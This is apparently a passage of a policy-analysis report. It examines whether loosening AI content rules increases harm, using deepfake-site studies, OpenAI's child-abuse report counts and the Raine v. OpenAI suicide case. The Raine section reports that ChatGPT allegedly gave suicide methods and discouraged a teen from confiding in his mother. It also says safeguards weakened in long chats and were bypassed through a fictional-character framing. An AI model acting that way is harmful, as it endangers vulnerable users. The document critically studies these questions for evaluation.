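On 4chan's board, people ask strangers to find or make sexual images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 randomly chosen posts that opened threads and found that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of a real person. Their paper later applies that figure to all posts on the board, but threads average about 12 posts, so most posts are replies. If the 3,294 extra posts a week had the usual mix of opening posts and replies, they would include about 280 new threads, about 240 of them requesting deepfakes. The sample covers the whole study period, so it can't show whether the share of opening posts requesting deepfakes changed after April.

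Website B's results are weaker evidence about deepfakes. Its "Fakes" label, for images altered to look like someone else, is the closest to deepfakes, and posts under it followed their synthetic control. The "AI-generated" label covers anything made with AI tools, which can include pictures of invented people. Website B had introduced that label recently, so some of the growth in posts under it may have come from users getting used to it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some users may also have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" for the same pictures.

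### One in ten

Three of 4chan's 12 other adult boards were excluded from the test because they had too little activity or their synthetic controls fitted badly. That left nine placebos to compare with the request board. The request board had the largest ratio of the ten, so its p-value was 1/10, the lowest possible with ten boards, however much posts had risen.

A study needs at least 19 comparison groups to reach the conventional 5% significance level and at least 99 to reach 1%. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) surveyed published studies and found that most had only a few dozen.

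Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count a result as significant if p is below 0.05 or equals the lowest value the test allows. The second criterion is too lenient, because with one deepfake board and one comparison board, a result would meet it half the time by chance. The 4chan result alone is therefore suggestive at best.

The three sites together are more convincing. If they were independent and nothing had happened, the chance that a deepfake or AI section would rank first for posts on all three would be roughly one in 4,000, even allowing for the three sections tested on Website B. So something probably increased this activity in 2025. But the same outside event could have raised posting on all three sites, so they aren't independent, and a low p-value doesn't identify that event.

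### What else could have caused the rise

The vote and the closure came a week apart, and the study uses weekly counts, so it can't separate their effects. Those effects may also have been opposite. If fear of the law had cut posting on Website A by 300 a week while users who came from MrDeepfakes added 1,037, the result would be the same increase of 737. Posting could therefore have risen overall even if the law deterred many people.

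Most of the law also wasn't operating yet. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the criminal penalties applied from 19 May 2025, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The researchers found no evidence that the three sites were taking images down, but the Act did not yet require them to. Visible enforcement came later. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) was published in June 2026, more than eight months after the study's data end. In the Justice Department's announcement, an official called the seizure "the first of many wins". The study is decent evidence that passing the law and giving a year's notice didn't deter people on these sites, but it can't show what effect enforcement would have.

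The rise on Website A began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks from illegal content by 16 March. Abadie advises moving the intervention to an earlier date in such cases. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved it to 16 March, the average increase went from 737.1 to 762.7 posts a week, and the ratio rose from 79.1 to 634.9. Much of the rise in the ratio probably came from moving the weeks with a growing gap out of the "before" period, where they had worsened the fit, so the larger ratio is not necessarily stronger evidence. The check confirms that posting rose, but it weakens the case that the vote or the closure started the rise.

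An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and its boards didn't return to their earlier trend until about 19 May. The comparison boards went through the same outage, so comparing against them removes much of its effect. But a gap between the two groups of boards would also appear if people who request images came back sooner than people who share cartoons.

Better tools are another possible cause, and synthetic control can't remove their effect here. If software for making deepfakes became easier to use in spring 2025, it would have increased posting in the deepfake sections and hardly affected the others. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers the same 4chan board in early 2026 and reports 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people in 41 days. An open model called Wan produced 66.5% of the videos. By then the board was receiving about 13,700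 posts a week, compared with an average of about 10,000 in the earlier study. This increase fits continuing growth from better tools at least as well as it fits a reaction to events ten months earlier.

### Spillover into the comparison group

A synthetic control assumes that the intervention doesn't affect the comparison sections, which is doubtful here. People who moved from MrDeepfakes to Website A might also have posted in its section for genuine pictures of celebrities. That would have raised the predicted number of posts and made the estimated effect too small. In the invented example, if these newcomers added 10 posts a week to both X and Y, the true effect would be 60 posts a week, not 50.

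The comparison could also overstate the deepfake section's growth. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real intimate images as well as fakes, and some pornography in the comparison sections may have been leaked without consent. If the law deterred people from posting leaks, activity in those sections would have fallen, making the deepfake section's growth look larger than it was. Existing users who switched from ordinary pornography to deepfakes would have the same effect.

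*Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Cao and Dowd, 2019) presents a way to estimate the main effect and the spillover together. Cao and Dowd applied it to a classic study of California's tobacco programme, which used other states as the comparison group, and found evidence of spillover there too. The analyst has to specify which groups the spillover could have reached, and a wrong guess introduces a new bias. On Website A, the celebrity section would be an obvious group to include.

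### Did people move, or did the activity grow?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved deepfake activity between sites, but they also report clear net growth. Their figures are hard to explain by people moving from MrDeepfakes. That site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, well under 200 a week, while Website A alone had 737 extra posts a week. Website A's extra contributors totaled about 2,560 over the 23 weeks, although only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. Some of the 2,560 may be people counted twice after a break, and a long video isn't equivalent to a post with one picture. People who had only watched videos on MrDeepfakes may also have started posting after it closed. Still, if every MrDeepfakes contributor had moved to Website A and kept posting at the old rate, most of the increase would remain unexplained.

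The forums also differ in their victims. Most people in MrDeepfakes videos were famous. Website A's deepfake section also requires some degree of fame, so MrDeepfakes users could naturally have moved there, but its rise began before MrDeepfakes closed. On 4chan, where the timing fits the closure better, most requests seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. Cui and colleagues likewise found that 55.8% of the items from the board showed people who weren't celebrities. Users who asked there for fake nudes of a classmate were probably not looking for the celebrity videos that MrDeepfakes mostly offered.

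A 2018 US law against online sex trafficking provides better evidence of displacement. Two large sex advertising sites closed within two weeks of Congress passing it. According to research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, advertisements on offshore sites and visits to them rose significantly within months, but the closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

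### What a developer's own logs would miss

Displacement creates the opposite problem for a developer that loosens a rule. Suppose an invented company allows its image generator to edit photos of real people, and the number of abusive edits rises from 1,000 to 4,000 a month. The increase could mean either of two things:

| Abusive edits per month | Before | After, if misuse is new | After, if misuse moved |
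|---|---|---|---|
| The company's tool | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All other tools | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 |

The company's logs contain only the first row, which is the same in both cases. Even a perfect synthetic control for that row would show 3,000 extra edits without showing whether the worldwide total rose by 3,000. Misuse that moves to the company from other tools may also become more harmful, for example if the company's fakes are more convincing.

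Researchers have to measure the second row where the images end up. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model made each image, and it attributed just over 42% of the sexual images to the Stable Diffusion family of open models. No developer has logs of what people make with these models on their own computers. If researchers repeated this count before and after a loosening, a larger share for the company's model would suggest displacement if the total stayed the same, and new misuse if the total also rose. The count would still miss images that people keep to themselves or send privately, and the detector can name the wrong model.

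### Comparison groups for a loosening

In a staged release, a developer could loosen a rule in one country first and use others as the comparison group. With 19 or more similar countries for comparison, the placebo test could reach the 5% level. But both images and users can cross borders. Website B's administrators said they would follow Britain's age-check rules while encouraging visitors to use a VPN, software that hides which country a person is in. People in the comparison countries could also use a VPN to reach the looser version, which would make its effect look smaller.

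Another product from the same company is a weaker comparison. The people who use a chatbot app differ from the software firms that buy access to the same model, so misuse may follow different trends in the two groups. Users may also switch to whichever product refuses less.

Comparing content categories within one product is probably the most practical option. If a company loosened its rules on violent fiction, it could compare requests for real threats with requests in an unrelated category, such as tax fraud. Both would rise with the number of users, and a new model or a better detector might affect both similarly. Neighbouring categories that remain forbidden can't serve as the comparison group, because a test of the slope claim has to measure misuse there as its outcome.

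A developer has an advantage over Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro because it knows the date of the loosening in advance. Abadie points out that researchers can calculate and publish the weights before an intervention, so that nobody can choose them to get the result they want. A developer could publish its comparison categories and weights a month before changing a rule. It would need a long record from before the change, ideally longer than the 25 weeks in the deepfake study.

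Small effects on rare harms would still be hard to detect. If a company normally recorded about 10 serious cases a week, the weekly count would often vary between 5 and 15 by chance. If loosening the policy added one case every two weeks, the increase could not be distinguished from that variation even after six months.

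## OpenAI's looser rules on sexual content and its reports of child abuse material

A company with ten serious cases a week has too few to reveal a small change, but OpenAI makes far more reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. In those two years, OpenAI also loosened several content rules and announced a plan to allow erotica. Sexual content involving minors stayed forbidden, so the CSAM reports are a natural place to look for spillover from permitted categories into forbidden ones.

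### What OpenAI permitted and what it postponed

OpenAI first banned erotica in late 2021. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026, traces the ban to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's technology. The game sometimes steered players into violent sexual exploitation they hadn't asked for, and it could turn a tame sexual prompt into a much more intense one. OpenAI's moderation tools couldn't separate the erotica it was willing to allow from the kinds it wasn't. This resembles spillover, and it happened with OpenAI's own models. But the account comes from unnamed people and includes no counts, and the models predate the training that teaches ChatGPT to refuse.

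The loosenings of early 2025 mostly concerned politically and culturally sensitive questions, in February's Model Spec, and pictures of public figures, in March's image generator, rather than sexual content. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* lets public figures opt out through a form, and bans intimate images made without consent and anything that sexualises children. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang described the general approach as a move away from blanket refusals and towards preventing real-world harm. OpenAI had said since mid-2024 that it was exploring how to allow erotica in suitable contexts, but its ban on erotica remained.

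In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" that would write erotica for verified adults. OpenAI planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, for text only. In January the company's outside advisers on well-being unanimously objected, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to the mode. Internal documents seen by the Journal listed "a drive toward more extreme or taboo content" among the risks, which is close to the slope claim.

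To keep minors out, OpenAI was relying on software that guesses a user's age. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that this software had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate it would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. If 5% of them looked for erotica, that would be 600,000. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as the rest of the industry's and would never be completely foolproof. OpenAI could misclassify fewer minors by requiring stronger signs of adulthood, but it would then lock out more adults. The 12% figure is about minors reaching permitted content, so it isn't evidence that ChatGPT would write forbidden content.

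OpenAI delayed the launch in March 2026. Later that month, it put the plan on indefinite hold to concentrate on business products, according to *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026). *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported in September that there was still no launch date and the existing limits on erotica remained in place. OpenAI revised its usage policies in November, and its summary of the changes (OpenAI, 2026) mentions clearer protections for children and teenagers but doesn't mention erotica.

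The loosening most relevant to sexual content therefore hasn't happened, so it can't have increased the reports by changing what ChatGPT writes. The publicity may still have led some people to ask ChatGPT for sexual content.

### What one report counts

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC reviews the reports and makes them available to police. OpenAI publishes the number of reports and the number of pieces of content in them for each half-year. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives both numbers for 2024, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives them for 2026.

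| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The counts cover the same six months of each year, so seasonal habits shouldn't distort the comparison. NCMEC also publishes each company's annual total, so subtracting 75,027 from OpenAI's 2025 total would give an approximate count for the second half.

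The number of reports does not measure how many users, victims or images were involved. OpenAI says in its notes to the 2025 figures that it may file several reports about one user, or about one image that appears in several accounts. It also files supplements when it learns more about a serious case, such as continuing abuse of a child, and counts each supplement as a report. A single report can contain many images. In both 2025 and 2026 there were slightly more reports than pieces of content, so at least a few hundred reports each time contained no content.

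Between 2024 and 2025 the number of reports grew 79-fold, which headlines rounded to 80. The number of pieces of content grew 23-fold, which is still a large rise but less than a third of the one in the headlines. The two figures differ because the average report contained 3.4 pieces of content in 2024 and one in 2025. OpenAI may have started filing a separate report for each image instead of one for each user. Or its cases may have changed, with fewer long investigations and more single uploads that software caught. If OpenAI had grouped its content in 2025 as it did in 2024, the same 74,559 pieces would have produced about 21,700 reports.

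Duplicates also inflate the count of content. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, fewer than half were unique. One child's pictures have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

At least some of OpenAI's reports are useful, though. NCMEC lists twelve companies, including xAI, for which more than half of their 2025 reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place, and OpenAI isn't among them.

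### Uploads, requests and generated images

Uploading an abuse image to ChatGPT is evidence of a grave crime, but a looser content policy didn't create the image, because the user already had it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload such images and ask for detailed descriptions of them or work them into sexual role play. It also describes users who ask the model to make new abuse material. OpenAI reports both uploads and requests to NCMEC, and its published total adds them together.

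For the slope claim they are different kinds of evidence:

| What happened | What an increase could mean |
|---|---|
| A user uploaded existing abuse material | More offenders on the service, more places to upload, or better detection |
| A user asked for abuse material and the model refused | Attraction, more users, or better detection |
| The model produced abuse material | Spillover, more attempts, or better detection |

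Suppose OpenAI's 75,027 reports consisted of 70,000 uploads, 5,000 refused requests and 27 generated images. If the next period brought 60,000 uploads, 5,000 refused requests and 270 generated images, the published total would fall by 13% even though generated images, the only direct sign of spillover, had risen tenfold.

NCMEC's figures for all companies suggest that generated images account for a small share of AI-related reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts about 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI. Amazon sent 1.1 million of these after scanning the data it uses for training. Among the rest, more than 145,000 concerned people who used AI tools to alter abuse files without writing a prompt, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate material by uploading images and adding text prompts. Just over 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed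 AI-made abuse images, and NCMEC doesn't separate the two groups. For another 133,000, NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was involved. These proportions may not hold for OpenAI, since companies offer different tools and search for different things.

Researchers would normally test for spillover directly with matched prompts, but OpenAI points out that US law forbids testing models with abuse material, even simulated material. OpenAI wants legislators to protect companies that do such tests responsibly. It has an interest in that protection, but the legal obstacle is real. Nobody outside the company can run the kind of test on abuse images that Weidener and colleagues ran on proteins, so researchers have to rely on the report counts more than is justified.

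The report counts would be especially weak evidence about the effects of adult mode. OpenAI bans people who try to get sexual stories about minors, but its description suggests that it reports them to NCMEC only when apparent abuse material is involved. If a text-only adult mode made ChatGPT more willing to write such stories, the counts might miss many of these failures.

### Dividing by users

OpenAI explained the increase in reports to WIRED, which first published *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The company said it had invested towards the end of 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports, more of its products had begun to accept image uploads, and its products had become more popular. ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier. The article adds that a rise in reports can reflect changes in a platform's moderation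 or its criteria for filing a report, rather than more abuse.

Growth in users is the easiest of these to remove. Dividing the growth in each total by four leaves

reports per user: 79.2 / 4 ≈ 20 times as many

pieces of content per user: 22.9 / 4 ≈ 5.7 times as many

User growth therefore explains only a small part of the rise. The 5.7 is the better figure, since the number of pieces doesn't depend on how OpenAI groups them into reports. Both figures are rough because the fourfold user growth is for August, after the half-year had ended, and covers only ChatGPT, while the reports also cover people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps.

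The remaining growth has at least three possible sources. Users may have uploaded more files each, OpenAI may have caught and reported a larger share of the abusive ones, or a larger share of uploads may have been abusive. With invented numbers, and treating all the content as uploads for simplicity, each of these rows multiplies to 5.7:

| Uploads per user | Share of abusive uploads reported | Share of uploads that were abusive |
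|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.7 times | Unchanged |
| 3 times | 1.9 times | Unchanged |
| Unchanged | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 3 times | 3.8 times | Half |

In the last row, the share of ChatGPT's uploads that contained abuse material fell sharply, yet OpenAI's count per user still rose nearly sixfold. The second row best fits OpenAI's explanation, which cited both more uploads and more reviewing. But OpenAI hasn't published the number of uploads or the share of abuse material it catches, so nobody outside the company can check that explanation.

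Even if the third row were true and the share of abusive uploads had tripled, that wouldn't implicate the looser policies. The Model Spec changed in February 2025 and the image generator arrived in March, so a total for January to June mixes the weeks before and after each change. The new generator was also more capable than the old one, which could attract offenders regardless of the rules on public figures. There is also no obvious reason why permission to draw a politician would lead someone to upload an abuse image. That permission might conceivably make the model laxer about images in general, but this effect should appear in the model's output, and OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for that.

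From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, reports and pieces of content both grew by 69%. Pieces per report stayed at one, so these two periods are easier to compare. If weekly users grew by more than 69%, reports per user fell. OpenAI's products also changed. Ars Technica notes that the 2025 count came too early to include Sora, the video app that OpenAI released that September. OpenAI dropped Sora in March 2026, but some of the 2026 reports may come from it.

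Other counts suggest a much smaller increase in AI-made material. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* says the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for abuse material online, recorded more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, up 14% on the year before. The charity has limited staff and methods, and it can't see what people do inside ChatGPT. Still, a rise of only 14% would be surprising if people had been making and sharing 80 times as much of this material.

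### What a sound baseline needs

An incident baseline is the rate of recorded incidents before a change, counted in the same way as afterwards. OpenAI's 947 reports from 2024 do not meet this definition. If the company had too few people to review what its software flagged, as its explanation suggests, the count partly reflects how many reviewers it employed. Hiring more reviewers would have raised the count even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

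A new law can also raise the number of reports. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* gives 5,976 trafficking reports for the first half of 2024 and 62,891 for the first half of 2025, and attributes the jump to the Act. The later figure is probably closer to the truth, but the tenfold rise doesn't measure how much trafficking grew. The Act also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report, which gave OpenAI and other companies a reason to report doubtful cases during the same period in which OpenAI's count rose 79-fold.

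Amazon and Google don't offer a usable comparison group for OpenAI, unlike the other sections of the pornography sites, which served as one for deepfakes. Amazon's scans of training data produced nearly three quarters of the AI-linked reports for 2025. Those reports don't reflect customer behavior, so including them could make OpenAI's growth look misleadingly modest. Google publishes its reports to NCMEC without separating the ones that involve AI.

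A usable baseline would count unique images and unique users rather than reports, because filing habits can't change those counts. OpenAI would count uploaded material, refused requests and generated material separately for each product, and divide each count by the activity that could produce it. Uploaded material would be divided by the total number of files uploaded, and generated images by the number of image requests. Monthly counts would show whether a rise began before or after a rule changed, which half-yearly counts usually can't. A year of monthly counts from before the change would also reveal any trend already under way.

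Detection will improve in the meantime, and nobody would want OpenAI to keep a bad filter for the sake of a tidy series. It can run the old and new methods side by side for a while and use the overlap to link the two. Suppose that in one month the old tool finds 1,000 abusive images and the new one finds 1,300 in the same uploads. Six months later the new tool finds 1,560. Then

1,560 / (1,300 / 1,000) = 1,200

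so the old tool would have found about 1,200, and the underlying rise is 20%, not 56%. This assumes that the ratio between the tools stays constant, which it may not if offenders turn to a kind of image that only the new one recognises.

OpenAI did something like this in November 2026, when it introduced a new classifier, software that scores images for signs of abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an evaluation on images that users had uploaded, in which the new tool flagged 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. Switching tools would therefore cut a count of flags by almost half but barely change a count of confirmed images, which is a good reason to count only what human reviewers have confirmed. Even among the new tool's highest-confidence flags, reviewers at fal, a company that tried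 it, confirmed only 72% as previously unknown abuse material.

The other change that month will be harder to adjust for. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to get abuse material, it now shows a warning, removes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours. Kumari writes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that repeated violations could lead to longer suspensions, account closure and reports to the authorities. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that it reported and banned any user who tried to generate or upload such material. If some first attempts now lead to a warning instead of a report, the published count of reports will fall even if just as many people try. It will also fall if the warnings deter people from trying again. Only a separate count of attempts could distinguish these two effects.

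OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that changes to products, policies or measurement methods may cause its figures to vary over time. A dated list of those changes beside the figures would be more useful than the warning. The list would matter most if OpenAI revived adult mode, because the months before the launch would then be the baseline. A baseline that began before the new classifier and warnings arrived in mid-November 2026 would mix figures counted in two different ways.

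### Databases that follow the press

Public incident databases avoid some of these problems because the companies don't compile them. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. People submit news articles and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD's monitor uses software to find relevant stories in the world's news. Both therefore mostly record what journalists choose to cover.

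Each entry covers one story, which may involve one victim or a hundred thousand. An article about OpenAI's 75,027 reports would probably count as one entry, as would an article about one arrest. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with self-harm and chatbots, where a few composite entries accounted for almost all the harms they counted for 2025. Counting entries would hide these differences in scale, while counting harms would make the total depend on a handful of articles.

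The dates of press coverage are also misleading. WIRED's article appeared in December 2025, but the reports it described dated from January to June. A database that used the publication date would place those reports two months after Altman announced adult mode, and a reader could mistake the entry for evidence that the announcement caused harm.

Loosening a policy also attracts press attention. Newspapers covered adult mode for months while it was unavailable to the public. The OECD's monitor records hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) as well as incidents, so this coverage could add to its total before anyone had used the product. If reporters looked harder at ChatGPT after a launch, they would find more incidents, just as a company with more reviewers does. Dividing by the number of articles about ChatGPT would partly correct for this. If incidents rose from 20 to 40 while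 articles rose from 5,000 to 10,000, the rate per article wouldn't have changed. But dividing by articles can overcorrect, because a real increase in harm also leads to more articles.

These databases are better for discovering that a kind of harm exists than for measuring how common it is. Grok's pictures of undressed people made the news because anyone on X could see them. A man who privately gets a chatbot to write about abusing a child will probably never appear in either database unless the police find him and the press reports on his trial.

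## ChatGPT's rules on suicide and the lawsuits over them

A family's lawsuit can also make private conversations with a chatbot public. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported that they filed an amended complaint on 22 October. In it, they blame Adam's death partly on two changes that loosened OpenAI's written rules, both with known dates.

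### The rules the family blames

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, starts from guidelines that OpenAI used from July 2022. It alleges that OpenAI weakened them on 8 May 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, and again on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. The family's account differs in places from OpenAI's texts:

| Date | What the family alleges | What OpenAI's text required |
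|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | OpenAI replaced refusal with an instruction to keep talking | Never encourage or enable self-harm, refuse to give suicide methods, and don't change or quit a conversation about mental health |
| February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off the list of disallowed content and merely urged care | The same three rules, with self-harm now in a section on risky situations |

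The 2022 rule was narrower than the family claims. A teenager who writes that he feels suicidal isn't clearly asking for content that promotes self-harm, so it's uncertain whether the rule required ChatGPT to refuse him. The 2024 instruction to stay in the conversation does look like a real change.

The case against the February revision is weaker. OpenAI (2025) kept the ban on encouraging self-harm word for word, at a rank that neither users nor outside developers can override, although *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, claims that OpenAI downgraded it to advice about taking care. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT refuses to describe suicide methods and gives a helpline number. The complaint concedes that the ban remained but argues that OpenAI knew the ban didn't work.

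OpenAI did move its self-harm ban. The May draft, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), listed it under dangerous information, next to weapons. The February version counts dangerous information as disallowed content and deals with self-harm elsewhere. It also replaces "not" with "never" in the rule that the model should not change or quit a conversation about mental health. Either edit might have affected ChatGPT's answers, but the family's evidence of this is Adam's own conversations, not a comparison of the model before and after.

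### How a rule about staying could lead to forbidden answers

Much of what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam was against the rules in both versions of the Model Spec. According to the complaint, it gave him details of suicide methods, offered to help with a suicide note and advised him not to open up to his mother. If the looser rules contributed to his death, they therefore did so indirectly.

If the rule change caused harm, it most likely did so by making conversations longer, because the model was not allowed to quit them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable over long exchanges. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, in which the model scored 100% when each test was a single message and 73.5% when the tests were longer conversations. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two sets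 of tests, but comparing releases only on single messages could miss a change like this one.

The family's lawyers also call the problem with long conversations a distraction from the rule change, even though that problem is the best explanation they have for how an instruction to keep talking could lead to answers that the same document forbids.

It is also uncertain when the changes reached ChatGPT. OpenAI noted in the May 2024 draft that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although parts came from guidance it had already used in training. ChatGPT may therefore have started staying in such conversations before 8 May or well after it. If OpenAI's models already lagged the Model Spec by up to three months, the February revision could have reached ChatGPT at any time from 12 February, two months before Adam's death, to mid-May, a month after it.

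### The message counts

The family says that Adam's use of ChatGPT soared after the February revision. *News Alert* gives these figures:

| | January 2025 | March 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats per day | A few dozen | 200 | 300 |
| Share containing self-harm language | 1.6% | 11% | 17% |

The complaint also says he spent under an hour a day on ChatGPT in December and nearly four hours a day by March. It says OpenAI's monitoring software flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm in December and more than 20 a week by April.

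The table has no figure for February, the month of the revision, so it would look the same whether the rise began on 12 February, two weeks earlier or three weeks later.

The figures also can't all be counts of the same thing. At 200 chats a day, 11% of them about self-harm, March alone would contain about 680 such chats. The first 11 days of April would add about 560. Yet the complaint gives a total of 377 messages flagged for self-harm. The lawyers may have searched for words that the software didn't flag, or included ChatGPT's replies. The figure of 300 may also be a peak, since elsewhere the complaint says that Adam sent over 300 messages "in a single day".

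In *News Alert*, the "tenfold" rise refers to the share of chats with self-harm language, but in the complaint it refers to the number of messages. If the share rose from 1.6% to 17% while daily chats rose from, say, 36 to 300, the number with self-harm language would have grown almost 90-fold.

The escalation is still clear, because every measure rose steeply. But a court would need daily counts from the full log, made under one definition, to find out when it began.

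### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded in November 2025. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a critical account by Orlins, a public defender, reports that the company accused Adam of breaking its terms of service and pointed out that he was a minor without parental consent. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards by claiming to be "building a character" for a story. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI cited his history of depression and a medication that could have worsened suicidal thoughts.

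The terms of service and the missing consent are relevant to who is responsible, but not to whether Adam would have lived under different rules. His earlier depression is relevant to the second question because it makes it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway. The complaint itself quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often did part of what the Model Spec required, but they don't show what it said next. The complaint describes a pattern in which ChatGPT mentioned a helpline and then went on discussing methods. As for the invented character, the complaint quotes ChatGPT suggesting that Adam might be asking for a piece of writing, shortly before he said so himself.

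Ferra.ru reports that a jury will hear the case. According to TIME, the family's lawyers have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. In October 2026, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* still described the claims in the families' wrongful-death suits as allegations that didn't establish liability.

### Why one log isn't enough

Adam began using ChatGPT four months after the May 2024 draft and the launch of GPT-4o, so his log contains nothing from before either. It does cover the months before February 2025, but in December he had already told ChatGPT that the possibility of suicide was calming, and by January it was discussing methods with him.

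His rising use after that has several possible explanations. The revision may have made ChatGPT more willing to keep discussing the subject. His crisis may have deepened for other reasons, leading him to write more and more often about death. ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, also stored more about him the longer he used it, which could have made the replies feel more personal even without a rule change. In the complaint, the family also blames the memory feature, GPT-4o's flattery and its human-like manner. Naming several causes helps the family if a jury is judging the whole product, but it makes it harder to single out the February revision as the cause.

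The logs of many users could separate some of these explanations. Suppose OpenAI took 10,000 users who had mentioned suicide and plotted their use by calendar date. A jump across the whole group in mid-February would suggest that something OpenAI did that month was responsible. OpenAI could then plot the same users' use by the time since each first mentioned suicide. If use climbed the same way whether that first mention came in October or in March, worsening crises or the accumulating memory would be the better explanation. Adam's log alone can't separate these explanations, because the calendar date and the time since his first mention advance together.

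His log also came to public attention because he died. People who die by suicide often decline in their last two months, whichever rules were in force. The logs of users who died by suicide before February 2025 would be a fairer comparison than Adam's own conversations from the previous autumn.

### One death and the death rate

A court asks whether the person who died would have lived if not for what the defendant did, but a regulator deciding whether to permit a looser policy would ask whether more people die because of it, and the answers can differ.

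Suppose 100 people in some large group of users would die by suicide in a year under an old rule, and 120 under a new one. The rate has risen by a fifth. If the new rule never saves anyone, it caused 20 of the 120 deaths, but nobody knows which 20. For a person about whom nothing else is known, the chance that the rule made the difference is

(R − 1) / R = (1.2 − 1) / 1.2 ≈ 17%

where R is the new rate divided by the old one. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. On these numbers alone, every one of the 120 families would lose, although the rule killed 20 people. The chance passes 50% only when the rate more than doubles.

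The reverse can happen as well. A model that stays in the conversation may comfort one user and harm another:

| Deaths in a year | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who would die under either rule | 70 | 70 |
| People whom only the old rule fails | 30 | 0 |
| People whom only the new rule fails | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Here 30 families could truthfully say that their relative would have lived under the old rule. The rate hasn't changed because the new rule saved 30 other people, who will never know that it did.

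Experts disagree about which kind of reply is safer. The February Model Spec lists as a violation a reply in which the model says it isn't comfortable with the topic and changes the subject. According to the complaint, a group of clinicians wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 recommending that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it isn't human, can't provide the support needed and wants the user to contact someone who can. That reply is closer to the old refusals, though much kinder than "I can't answer that."

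A jury in the Raine case will know far more about Adam than anyone could learn from these averages. His conversations might persuade jurors that he acted on something ChatGPT told him, and therefore that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Whether the change in rules contributed is a separate question, which depends on what would have happened if he had used ChatGPT under the 2022 rules.

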